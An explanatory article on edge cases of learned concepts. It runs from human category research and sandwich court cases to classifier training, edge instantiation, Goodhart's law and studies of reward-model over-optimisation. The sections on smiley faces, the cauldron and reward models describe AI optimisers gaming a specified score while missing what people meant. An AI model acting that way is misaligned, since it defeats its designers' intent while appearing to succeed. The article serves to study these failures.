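# Edge cases of learned concepts: how an input can meet a specified goal and miss what people meant, and what adversarial examples show about it

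## What a concept is to a person and to a trained classifier

In artificial intelligence (AI), an edge case of a concept is an item that passes the test for the concept but that the people who set the test would clearly refuse to count. Edge cases arise because a machine can only work towards a goal that someone has put into a form it can check. A programmer may write a rule, or may label examples and have a program derive a criterion from them. Both methods usually work on the cases people had in mind, but neither guarantees the right result on cases nobody thought of. A machine that searches hard for ways to pass the test can find some of those cases.

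Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs trained to name what a picture shows. Since 2013, computer scientists have known how to make adversarial examples for these programs, which are inputs constructed or selected so that the program's answer differs from a person's. By then, linguists, philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people decide what falls under a word. Their work matters here because we need some account of what people mean before we can say that a machine has missed it.

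Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for a sandwich. The intended concept covers whatever the people who set the goal would, on reflection, count as a sandwich. The specified criterion is the rule, score or test that decides whether the robot has met the goal, such as "filling between two pieces of bread". A learned concept is a criterion that a system acquired from examples, and it can be observed in which inputs the system accepts. If an engineer trains a program on photographs labelled "sandwich" or "something else" and uses the program's answer to decide whether the robot has succeeded, the learned concept becomes the specified criterion. Calling it a concept does not imply that the program understands what a sandwich is.

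### Seven sandwiches

The table compares how a person, the bread rule and an image classifier with a sandwich class would label seven cases. The person's answers come from ordinary usage, except those for the hot dog and the burrito, which pollsters and judges have looked into. The classifier's answers are expectations based on how such programs work and how people usually label food photographs.

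| Case | A person | "Filling between two pieces of bread" | An image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham sandwich | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hot dog | People disagree | No, unless the roll comes apart | Depends on the training labels |
| Burrito | Courts disagree | No, there is one tortilla | Depends on the training labels |
| Plastic display sandwich | No | No, plastic is not bread | Probably yes |
| Poisoned sandwich | Yes, but nobody should eat it | Yes | Yes |
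| Photograph of a sandwich | No | No | Yes |
| Sandwich one millimetre wide | No | Yes | Probably yes in close-up, no from across a table |

A borderline case is one on which people disagree or waver, so someone has to decide where to draw the line. Hot dogs and burritos are borderline cases for the concept of a sandwich, and if a robot brought a hot dog to someone who asked for a sandwich, a good many people would find that acceptable. In an edge case, people already agree on the answer and the criterion is wrong. A sandwich one millimetre wide meets the rule because it has bread on both sides and filling in the middle, but anybody who ordered a sandwich and got this one would send it back.

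Whether something is an edge case depends on the criterion, so changing the criterion can remove some edge cases and add others. The bread rule excludes the plastic sandwich if someone checks the material, but a classifier that receives only a picture will probably accept it. A classifier that accepts the photograph of a sandwich is correct by its own labels, because every input to an image classifier is an image and the label "sandwich" has always meant "this picture shows a sandwich". The mistake comes when an engineer uses the classifier to check whether there is a sandwich in the room, since a robot could then pass the check by holding a photograph up to the camera.

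The poisoned sandwich gets a yes in all three columns. A person who learns about the poison still considers it a sandwich, though a deadly one. The problem is the choice of goal. The person wanted lunch and said "sandwich" because a sandwich is usually fine for lunch. A better sandwich detector would not help, because the present one classifies the sandwich correctly. If the intended concept is "something I can safely eat for lunch", then "sandwich" is a specified criterion for it, and the poisoned sandwich is an edge case of that criterion. Writers on AI safety use a poisoned burrito in much the same way when they discuss conservative concepts, which are simple rules that cover the known good examples and accept as little else as possible.

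The millimetre-wide sandwich is harder to classify. Someone might insist that it is a sandwich, only a useless one, and so fails in its purpose as the poisoned one does. The difference seems to be that people have other words for it, such as "sliver" or "crumb", and no other word for the poisoned sandwich. But a thing's size affects what people call it partly because size affects whether it can serve its purpose, so we should not expect a sharp line between the two kinds of failure.

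### How people draw category boundaries

The linguist William Labov (1973), in *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings*, showed people drawings of cup-like vessels and asked them to name each one. The vessels differed in, among other things, how wide they were for their depth. Nearly everyone called the narrow ones cups. As the vessels widened, more and more people said "bowl", but there was no single width at which everyone switched. Labov also asked people to imagine the vessels holding coffee or food. When they imagined food, people switched to "bowl" at smaller widths, even though the drawings were the same.

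In the same years the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied how members within a category's boundary differ. According to Rosch and Mervis, many categories have a prototype, meaning the clearest cases or best examples, and the other members range from better examples to poorer ones. People can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of the category. An orange is a good example of a fruit and a squash is a poor one. Rosch's 1975 ratings cover 552 items in ten categories. They are now also used to test language models, since *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) put them into machine-readable form together with two other classic datasets.

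A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds, so typicality ratings alone do not show that categories have blurred edges. *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) provides more direct evidence. Thirty Princeton students were given 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and answered yes or no on whether the item belonged to the category. They did this in two separate sessions, and another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The first group agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on highly typical items, such as a chair as furniture, and on unrelated items, such as a cucumber as furniture. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts the rate of changed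 answers on borderline items at up to 22 percent.

The inconsistency within one person is the more informative result, because people who merely held different but sharp definitions would each give the same answers at the second session. Part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and the hot dog is an example. YouGov's *Accounting for taste* reports a poll of 1,126 American adults in October 2025 in which 40% called a hot dog a sandwich and 53% did not. Among people aged 65 and over, 54% said it was one, against 35% of younger adults. Respondents agreed more about the hamburger, which 73% called a sandwich and 23% did not. In Marist Poll's *The Hot Dog Debate, August 2025* (2025), 1,542 adults chose which of two statements came closer to their view, and 38% chose the one that calls a hot dog a sandwich, while 62% chose the other. The yes share is nearly the same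 in both polls, but the no share is higher in Marist's, which may mean that people who are unsure lean towards no when a pollster gives them only two answers.

The psychologist James Hampton offers a simple model that connects typicality with membership. In Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, both depend on one quantity, the similarity *s* of an item to the prototype. Typicality goes on rising with similarity. The degree of membership *M*, which Hampton measures as the share of people who say yes, stays near zero for dissimilar items, climbs through a middle region and levels off at one. With the S-shaped cumulative normal curve Φ that Hampton uses for it, this is

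*M* = Φ((*s* − τ) / σ),

where τ is the similarity at which half the people say yes and σ sets the width of the blurred region. Robins and penguins both lie well above τ, so nearly everyone calls them birds, and the robin still gets the higher typicality rating. Hampton tested the curve on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, on 482 items in 17 categories, and found that it fits well as a first approximation. The exceptions are instructive. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, traced the deviations partly to items that people did not know well, and to things that people associate with a category although they do not belong to it.

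The model needs to be changed for some words. The best example of "bird" is somewhere near the middle of the range of birds. But Hampton notes that more aggressive people are better examples of "bully", with no obvious upper limit. "Tall" works the same way. "Sandwich" presumably does not, because a sandwich with ever more filling stops being a good one. A criterion that gives points for filling treats "sandwich" like "tall", so it gives its highest scores to things no one would offer as a typical sandwich.

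### The burrito in court

When people disagree about what counts as a sandwich, a judge may still have to give one answer. In 2006 PR Restaurants, which ran twenty-two Panera Bread outlets, asked a Massachusetts court for an injunction against its landlord, the White City Shopping Center, which was about to let space to the Mexican chain Qdoba. PR's lease barred the landlord from renting to another sandwich shop, and the decision depended on the definition of a sandwich, according to the law-review article *Constructing the Sandwich* (2019). Judge Jeffrey Locke ruled against PR. According to *The Real McCoy* (2006), a commentary written soon afterwards, he held that the word was not ambiguous, that its dictionary meaning governed the lease, and that this meaning requires two pieces of bread. If PR wanted a broader meaning, it should have written one into the lease. *Judge Rules That a Burrito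 Is Not a Sandwich* (2009) reports that the ruling also cited testimony from a chef and a former senior federal agriculture official.

Dictionaries define a sandwich more broadly than the ruling suggests. Seacoast Current's *Is a Burrito a Sandwich?* quotes a Merriam-Webster entry that also allows "a split roll". That definition includes hot dogs, which a strict two-piece rule excludes.

An Indiana court reached the opposite result about burritos on May 13, 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *As a Matter of Law, Is a Taco a Sandwich?* (2024). The developer, Quintana, had agreed to keep restaurants off his land in Fort Wayne, except for places that sell made-to-order sandwiches like Subway's. The exception did not cover traditional fast food such as McDonald's, or places with outdoor seating, drive-through service or alcohol. Quintana wanted to let the space to a taco restaurant,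 but the local plan commission rejected an amendment that would have named it. The court upheld the rejection but said the amendment was unnecessary because tacos and burritos were "Mexican-style sandwiches". It said Greek gyros, Indian naan wraps and Vietnamese banh mi would also have qualified.

Each judge was interpreting one document for one dispute, so both rulings can stand. Judging by its wording, the Indiana restriction was meant to keep out a certain kind of restaurant, and a taco counter without a drive-through is very similar to a Subway in the ways neighbours would notice. Purpose arguably favoured Panera in Massachusetts too, because a person who has just bought a burrito is unlikely to buy a sandwich next door, but Judge Locke kept to the common meaning of "sandwich". The US Supreme Court made a comparable choice in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), when it classed tomatoes as vegetables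 for tariff purposes. The justices acknowledged that a tomato is botanically a fruit but went by how people speak and what they serve at dinner. There is no ruling to report on the hot dog, and *Are Burritos Sandwiches*, which compares the two burrito cases, leaves that question to a future court.

### What "the human concept" can mean

People disagree about hot dogs and change their minds about bookends, so it may seem odd to speak of the human concept of anything. This is partly because some words are ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models handle contested terms, distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has fuzzy limits. "Harmful" is ambiguous between physical and emotional harm, among other meanings, while "tall" is vague. The tomato case involved ambiguity, and no vagueness remained once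 the Court had chosen between the botanical and culinary senses. The cups that shade into bowls involve vagueness, so choosing a sense does not help classify them.

*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) reviews some philosophical accounts of vagueness. On one view, a vague word has an exact cutoff that nobody knows, and people hesitate over borderline cases because they don't know where it is. Prototype accounts treat membership as a matter of degree, much as Hampton does. In supervaluationism, which Kit Fine set out in 1975, a statement is "supertrue" if it is true under every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, and "superfalse" if it is false under every one.

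Fine's idea lets us define an edge case even when people disagree. Let *A* be the set of acceptable boundaries for "sandwich". The ham sandwich falls inside every boundary in *A*. The hot dog falls inside some and outside others, so it is borderline. A criterion *C* has an edge case at an item *x* if *C* accepts *x* and no boundary in *A* includes it. People don't have to agree about the hot dog to use this definition, because a strict Northeasterner and a permissive retiree can have quite different views of what a sandwich is and still both reject the plastic one.

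The definition assumes that the boundaries in *A* already cover every possible item, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt it. In *Verifiability* (1945) he imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Existing usage doesn't settle whether it is a cat, because nobody ever needed to decide. Waismann called this the open texture of words and distinguished it from vagueness. A legislature can remove vagueness by fixing a cutoff, but no definition anticipates everything that might turn up. For some strange inputs, what people "would, on reflection, count" is partly a decision they make when the case arrives. This limits the notion of an intended concept, but it seems to matter less for the examples in the table. Few people have ever considered a sandwich one millimetre wide, but they would probably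 refuse it at once, whereas they couldn't so easily decide whether Waismann's creature is a cat.

### How a classifier learns a class

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each dot, or pixel, has a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The classifier is a function that takes these values and returns a probability for each class in a set its makers fixed in advance.

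The function has adjustable numbers inside it called weights, often many millions. From the pixels and the weights it computes a score for each class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 2 for "sandwich", 1 for "hot dog" and 0 for "other". The formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two classes, it reduces to an S-shaped curve in the difference between the scores, which is nearly the same shape as Hampton's curve for people's yes and no answers. A person and a classifier therefore differ more in what goes into the score than in the shape of the boundary.

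Training adjusts the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier did on a labelled example, and a usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. If the label on the picture is "sandwich", the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If the label is "hot dog", it is about 1.41. The gradient is the list of numbers that tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Training software computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

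θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, *L* is the average loss on the batch and η is the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which attackers use to find adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that alter the model's answer and not a person's.

Engineers keep some labelled pictures out of the training set. They measure how often the classifier's most probable class is correct on this test set to detect a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures.

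The makers of a dataset decide the borderline cases, often without meaning to. COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2014, has separate classes for "sandwich" and "hot dog", so a classifier trained on it will learn that a hot dog is not a sandwich. The standard ImageNet list of 1,000 classes includes the hot dog, the cheeseburger and the burrito, but not the sandwich. Because the softmax makes the probabilities of the available classes add up to one, a classifier trained on that list must divide all its probability for a ham sandwich among cheeseburgers, bread and other things. It cannot return "none of these" unless someone adds such a class.

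### Why examples leave the rule open

The same example can fit many concepts, a problem for learners that is older than computers. Soja (1987), in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, describes a mother who points at a cup and says "cup". The word could mean a kitchen object, a thing with a flat bottom, a thing three-quarters full of liquid, or red. The possible meanings are endless, yet children learn words quickly, so they must bring something to the task that rules out most of these meanings.

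A small calculation shows how little labelled examples determine by themselves. Suppose we describe every item by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has bread, whether the bread is in two pieces, whether it is edible, and whether it is longer than a finger. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. A rule for "sandwich" assigns yes or no to each description, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Labelling twenty items with different descriptions fixes twenty of the 1,024 answers and leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁴ rules that fit all the examples. For any description without a label, exactly half of the remaining rules say yes and half say no, so the examples alone carry no information about it. More labels reduce the number of rules, but the same argument applies to every description still without one. For photographs of 150,528 values, the labelled ones will always be a tiny fraction of the possible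 ones.

A learner can generalize beyond its examples only by preferring some rules to others. Children seem to prefer rules about whole objects and their kinds. In a neural network, the usual image classifier, the preference comes from the network's structure, starting weights and training procedure, and nobody has written it down as a list of rules. This preference often suits photographs well, which is why classifiers work on new pictures, but it doesn't have to match people's preferences in every case.

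A classifier might be trained on pictures in which every sandwich is real, cut across, on a plate, and fills most of the frame. One rule that fits these pictures is "layers of filling between slices of bread". Another is "two roughly parallel brown edges with something colourful in between". "Bread-coloured texture near the rim of a plate" may also fit, if the other pictures contain few plates. The three rules then give the same answers on the training set and have the same loss, so nothing in the data leads gradient descent to favour the one that a person would pick. The rules give different answers for a sandwich in a hand, or a stack of books with brown covers.

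A test set from the same source as the training set will not expose the difference, because its sandwiches will be on plates too. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000 on pictures sampled in the same way. This bound does not apply to pictures that such sampling would never produce, which are the ones that somebody looking for edge cases will try.

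A classifier can get an image wrong because the image lacks the necessary information, or despite the image containing it, and the wrong answer alone may not show which happened. A picture of a poisoned sandwich may show no sign of the poison, and a good plastic sandwich may produce the same pixels as a real one. No amount of training would let a classifier tell two identical images apart, and a person who saw only the images would fail too. In the second kind of error, a person answers correctly from the same image that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial examples are valuable evidence because they are errors of this second kind, so missing information can't explain why the person and the classifier answer differently.

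### Category judgements in language models

Language models, programs trained to predict text, learn words from far more examples than any image classifier, and from far more varied ones, so their categories might be closer to people's. Recent studies make it possible to check this on the kind of material that Rosch and her successors used.

Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic datasets and examined more than forty models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used a clustering program to sort the items by the closeness of their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, into as many groups as people had used. They then measured the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is a perfect match. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layers, and BERT-large, a small model of 340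 million parameters, reached 0.60. The models matched human ratings of typicality less well. The rank correlation between those ratings and an item's closeness to its category name stayed below 0.15 for most models that generate text and was 0.38 for BERT.

The study required access to embeddings, so these figures leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Distances between embeddings may also differ from the answers a model would give. A model might place the robin and the penguin equally near "bird" and still reply, if asked, that the robin is the better example. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used a method somewhat closer to asking. It measured how predictable Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" were to language models, and compared the item that people named most readily with the one they named least readily, such as a tumbler and a shot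 glass as kinds of glass. The models did well by the standard of earlier work, which had found only a moderate correlation between models and people.

How accurately a model can predict people's judgments depends on how much people agree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were less accurate than the estimated ceiling based on people's agreement with each other, which was only about 68%. Guessing would give 33%.

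*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. With finely divided senses, a top model scored 0.549 for agreement, significantly below the expert reviewers' 0.600. With the senses merged into broader groups, it agreed with lexicographers about as well as they agreed with one another. The difference at this broader level was not significant under any of the sense lists the researchers tried, though the model fell within the experts' own range of disagreement under only one of them. McCloskey and Glucksberg found a similar pattern in their students, with high agreement on broad and central distinctions and lower agreement where people were themselves unsure.

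These studies used ordinary words and things. Rosch did not ask about sandwiches one millimetre wide, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's harder items, such as bookends, are hard because people waver over them. A model that matched people on every item in these lists would have learned the centre of each category and perhaps its blurred boundary. We still would not know how it would answer on items far outside the lists, including ones designed to get a high score from it, just as we would not know this for an image classifier with a perfect test result.

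## Why a search for the highest score finds strange cases

A classifier's mistakes on odd inputs do little harm when it only labels photographs people take, because few of those are odd. The mistakes matter more when a machine uses the classifier's score to decide what to make. A kitchen robot that compares a million possible sandwiches and makes the highest-scoring one will pass over the typical ones if something stranger scores higher. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme and unnatural instance of the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the argument for it, and the fullest statement is *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital.

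### Hibbard's smiling faces

The best-known example began as a proposal for making advanced machines safe. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that designers should give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. In effect, the learned concept of happiness would be the specified criterion. Hibbard saw some of the danger, and warned that a machine whose values were reduced to a single number, such as average human happiness, might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

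In a 2003 message quoted in Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins would also satisfy such a criterion. In a later book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces and asked whether a machine with enough power would cover the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, a distinction that even a simple neural network can learn.

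Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is not the same as deciding which of them belongs to a category. He imagines a training set with smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The set contains no molecular smiley faces, so a rule that counts them as smiles fits the labels as well as one that doesn't. A very capable machine would detect that a molecular face is unlike anything in the training set, but the labels would give it no basis for classifying the face as negative.

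Yudkowsky seems to be right on this narrow point. Hibbard could have added tiny smiley faces to the training set as negative examples, and the network would probably have learned to reject them, but somebody would have had to think of them first. The exchange doesn't settle how likely a network is to accept them without those examples, because that depends on which rules the network tends to learn.

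Yudkowsky also considers a machine that has learned exactly what a human smile is. It might still force people's faces into permanent smiles. Its concept would be correct, but the goal would be badly chosen, as with the poisoned sandwich.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the score leaves out something that people care about. Arbital defends this condition by arguing that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would also be the best one. The argument also requires the machine to rank options by score and take the highest it can find, though whether AI systems have to work like this is a separate question. Finally, it requires that nothing else in the machine steers it towards what its designers meant. For this, Arbital relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence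 can go with almost any goal.

A search finds a strange case only if some strange option outscores all the normal ones. The assumptions so far don't guarantee this, because an incomplete score could still be highest for an ordinary ham sandwich. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a reason to expect it. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

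A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has one slab of finished sandwich, 1,000 millimetres long and 100 deep, and its score is the number of sandwiches it cuts from the slab. Its knife cannot make pieces smaller than a millimetre in either direction. With *n* pieces, each *w* millimetres wide and *d* deep, the robot has to

maximise *n*, subject to *n* × *w* × *d* ≤ 100,000, *w* ≥ 1 and *d* ≥ 1.

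A person would probably cut eight pieces of 125 by 100. The table gives the highest-scoring cut under three sets of rules.

| The owner's rule about size | Highest-scoring piece | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 mm | 100,000 |
| At least 100 mm wide | 100 × 1 mm | 1,000 |
| At least 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep | 100 × 100 mm | 10 |

Width and depth aren't in the score, but they go to their lowest permitted values because the robot can turn any spare width or depth into more pieces. The plates' colour isn't in the score either, but the robot gains nothing by changing it. A variable left out of the score goes to an extreme only if changing it raises the score, so the "often" in Russell's statement is necessary.

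It also matters that the robot is maximising something. A reply to Russell, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, notes that his claim is less obvious when the variables only need plausible values. If the owner asks for exactly eight pieces, every size up to 125 by 100 gets the full score, so the goal favours no particular size. But if the robot breaks the tie by saving bread, it will cut eight crumbs of one square millimetre each.

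### How often the best option is strange

Strange options may be so rare that nobody meets one by accident. Suppose they make up a share *p* of all the options. If a machine draws *N* options at random and every strange option outscores every normal one, the chance that the best of them is strange is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table uses *p* = one in a million. To show how the winner's quality changes, it also assumes that the true values of normal options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each normal option's score equals its true value. A strange option has a true value of −5 and a score of 10, which no normal option will reach in practice.

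| Options considered | Chance that the best is strange | Average score of the best | Average true value of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8.1 | −1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Across all the options, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.9999, so the score is an excellent criterion by any ordinary check. As the machine considers more options, the average true value rises until the number is somewhere above 10,000, then collapses while the score keeps rising.

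Testing can miss the problem. If engineers run 1,000 tests in which the machine picks the best of 100 options, there is a 90% chance that they never see a strange winner. They would need about 30,000 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet a machine that uses the same criterion to pick from ten million options will choose a strange one nearly every time. Yudkowsky made this point without the arithmetic in 2003, when he wrote that the scheme with the mannequins "will appear to work" until the AI can physically replace people.

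Engineers could catch the problem by testing the machine on as many options as it will later search, since a single run with ten million options would almost certainly expose it. This doesn't help if the machine gains new options after the tests.

The calculation also depends on the strange options having higher scores. If they scored no better than normal ones, the best option would be strange one time in a million, no matter how many options the machine considered. Real systems also don't draw options at random. A program that follows a gradient or reasons about the criterion may find a strange option much sooner than in the table, or may never reach one.

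### Four proposed repairs

Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to discuss several ways to prevent edge instantiation. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. Instead, the machine floods the workplace. In the simplest case, it does this because its score goes up with the amount of water.

The obvious repair is to forbid the bad cases, which works if the list of prohibitions is complete. In Arbital's version, the designer tells the machine to move no more than 50 kilograms of material, and the machine builds other machines, which flood the room instead. With the slab, a ban on narrow pieces produces wide pieces one millimetre deep, but adding a ban on shallow pieces gives ten good sandwiches. A workplace has far more dimensions to list than the slab's two, so the claim that prohibitions fail is plausible for machines with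 many options but wrong as a general rule. Conservative concepts are an attempt to exclude the unlisted cases too.

The designer might instead cap the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water adds nothing. According to Arbital, a machine that maximises its expected score can still raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. This is correct if the score includes no penalty for extra effort. But the gain is only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 for building helpers would outweigh it. The designer then has to decide which actions to penalise, which brings back some of the difficulty of listing prohibitions.

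Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron. Flooding the room also meets this standard, so whether the machine does it depends on how it comes up with plans. Arbital suggests that some part of the program might favour the flooding plan for an unrelated reason, such as its using less disk space, and that building a second machine that maximises might also count as good enough. The argument doesn't show that either is likely. If a machine takes the first acceptable plan from a source in which one acceptable plan in a million is strange, it will choose a strange plan one time in a million. Satisficing helps a good deal in that case, but it doesn't rule out strange plans.

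The remaining repair is to penalise large effects on the world. According to Arbital, no known formula matched what people mean by a large effect, and some edge cases have only small effects. The second objection clearly holds, since a robot that serves a sandwich one millimetre wide has little effect on the world. But the penalty would still be worth having, because it would rule out the flood, which people most need to prevent.

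### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied these forms to scores that a machine has learned. The regressional and extremal forms matter most here.

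Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the score is the true value *X* plus an independent error *Z*. An option with a very high score probably has both a good true value and a lucky error. If *X* and *Z* both have a mean of 0 and follow normal distributions, the expected true value of an option with score *s* is

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

With equal variances, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The buyer is disappointed, but options with higher scores are still better on average, so searching more does no harm.

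Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between score and value breaks down outside the usual range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on answers in which longer was always better. The scorer may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search for high scores will then produce answers much longer than is helpful. Edge instantiation is mainly a claim about extremal Goodhart, and the falling true values in the table above are an example of it.

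Noise can also do harm if very large errors are common enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, review mathematical results on the tails of two distributions, which describe how quickly very large true values and very large errors become rare. Selecting for the score remains useful if very large true values are more common than very large errors. As large errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. An unknown tail need not be heavy, but they expect a heavy one because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the score leaves out. This reasoning is close to Russell's argument and has the same limits.

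### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models have long used learned scores as targets. A reward model is a program trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, or they have the language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*.

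Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons from the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

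They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave at the start. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* for its square root, the gain in gold score was close to

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If a proxy gave its best results at best-of-32, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Training with reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

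Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise cannot cause a decline. They had also seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better, as Russell's argument predicts for a neglected variable. Their gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any further mismatch between people's comparisons and what they really want.

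More accurate scorers don't always solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges wrote better stories at their peak, as rated by a larger judge.

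One of their results shows how little a fixed test can reveal. Training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writing model trained with the improved judge was rated higher for a while, peaking at 803, but by step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, slightly below the 542 reached with the untrained judge at that step. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings also come from a learned judge, and a limited follow-up with a different one was inconclusive.

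If too much search does harm, developers can limit it, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. Allowing *K* to grow beyond about log *M* therefore brings no further gain. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy: going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises √log *M* by only 41%. They tested the dependence on *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-8,192, again with a large reward model in place of people, and it fitted well. The formula covers the best gain available and doesn't predict how far the true value falls when a developer searches too hard.

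Developers often limit the search by subtracting a divergence penalty from the score. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine pursuing a fixed score for outcomes will bring about a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability to the right level gives valuable results. The conditions are strong. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where optimising an arbitrary goal leaves people far worse off than a machine that knows nothing,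 such as an untrained robot that falls over. They also acknowledge that most of the failures in earlier work were benign.

### Written scorers and learned ones

Reward models, like Hibbard's smile detector, are learned scorers, and nobody can tell from their weights which inputs they will score highly. A written scorer, such as the rule for the cauldron, a game's points system or a set of software tests, can fail just as badly, but an engineer can usually find the responsible rule and change it. With a learned scorer, the engineer has to collect new examples, train again, and hope that the change carries over to similar cases.

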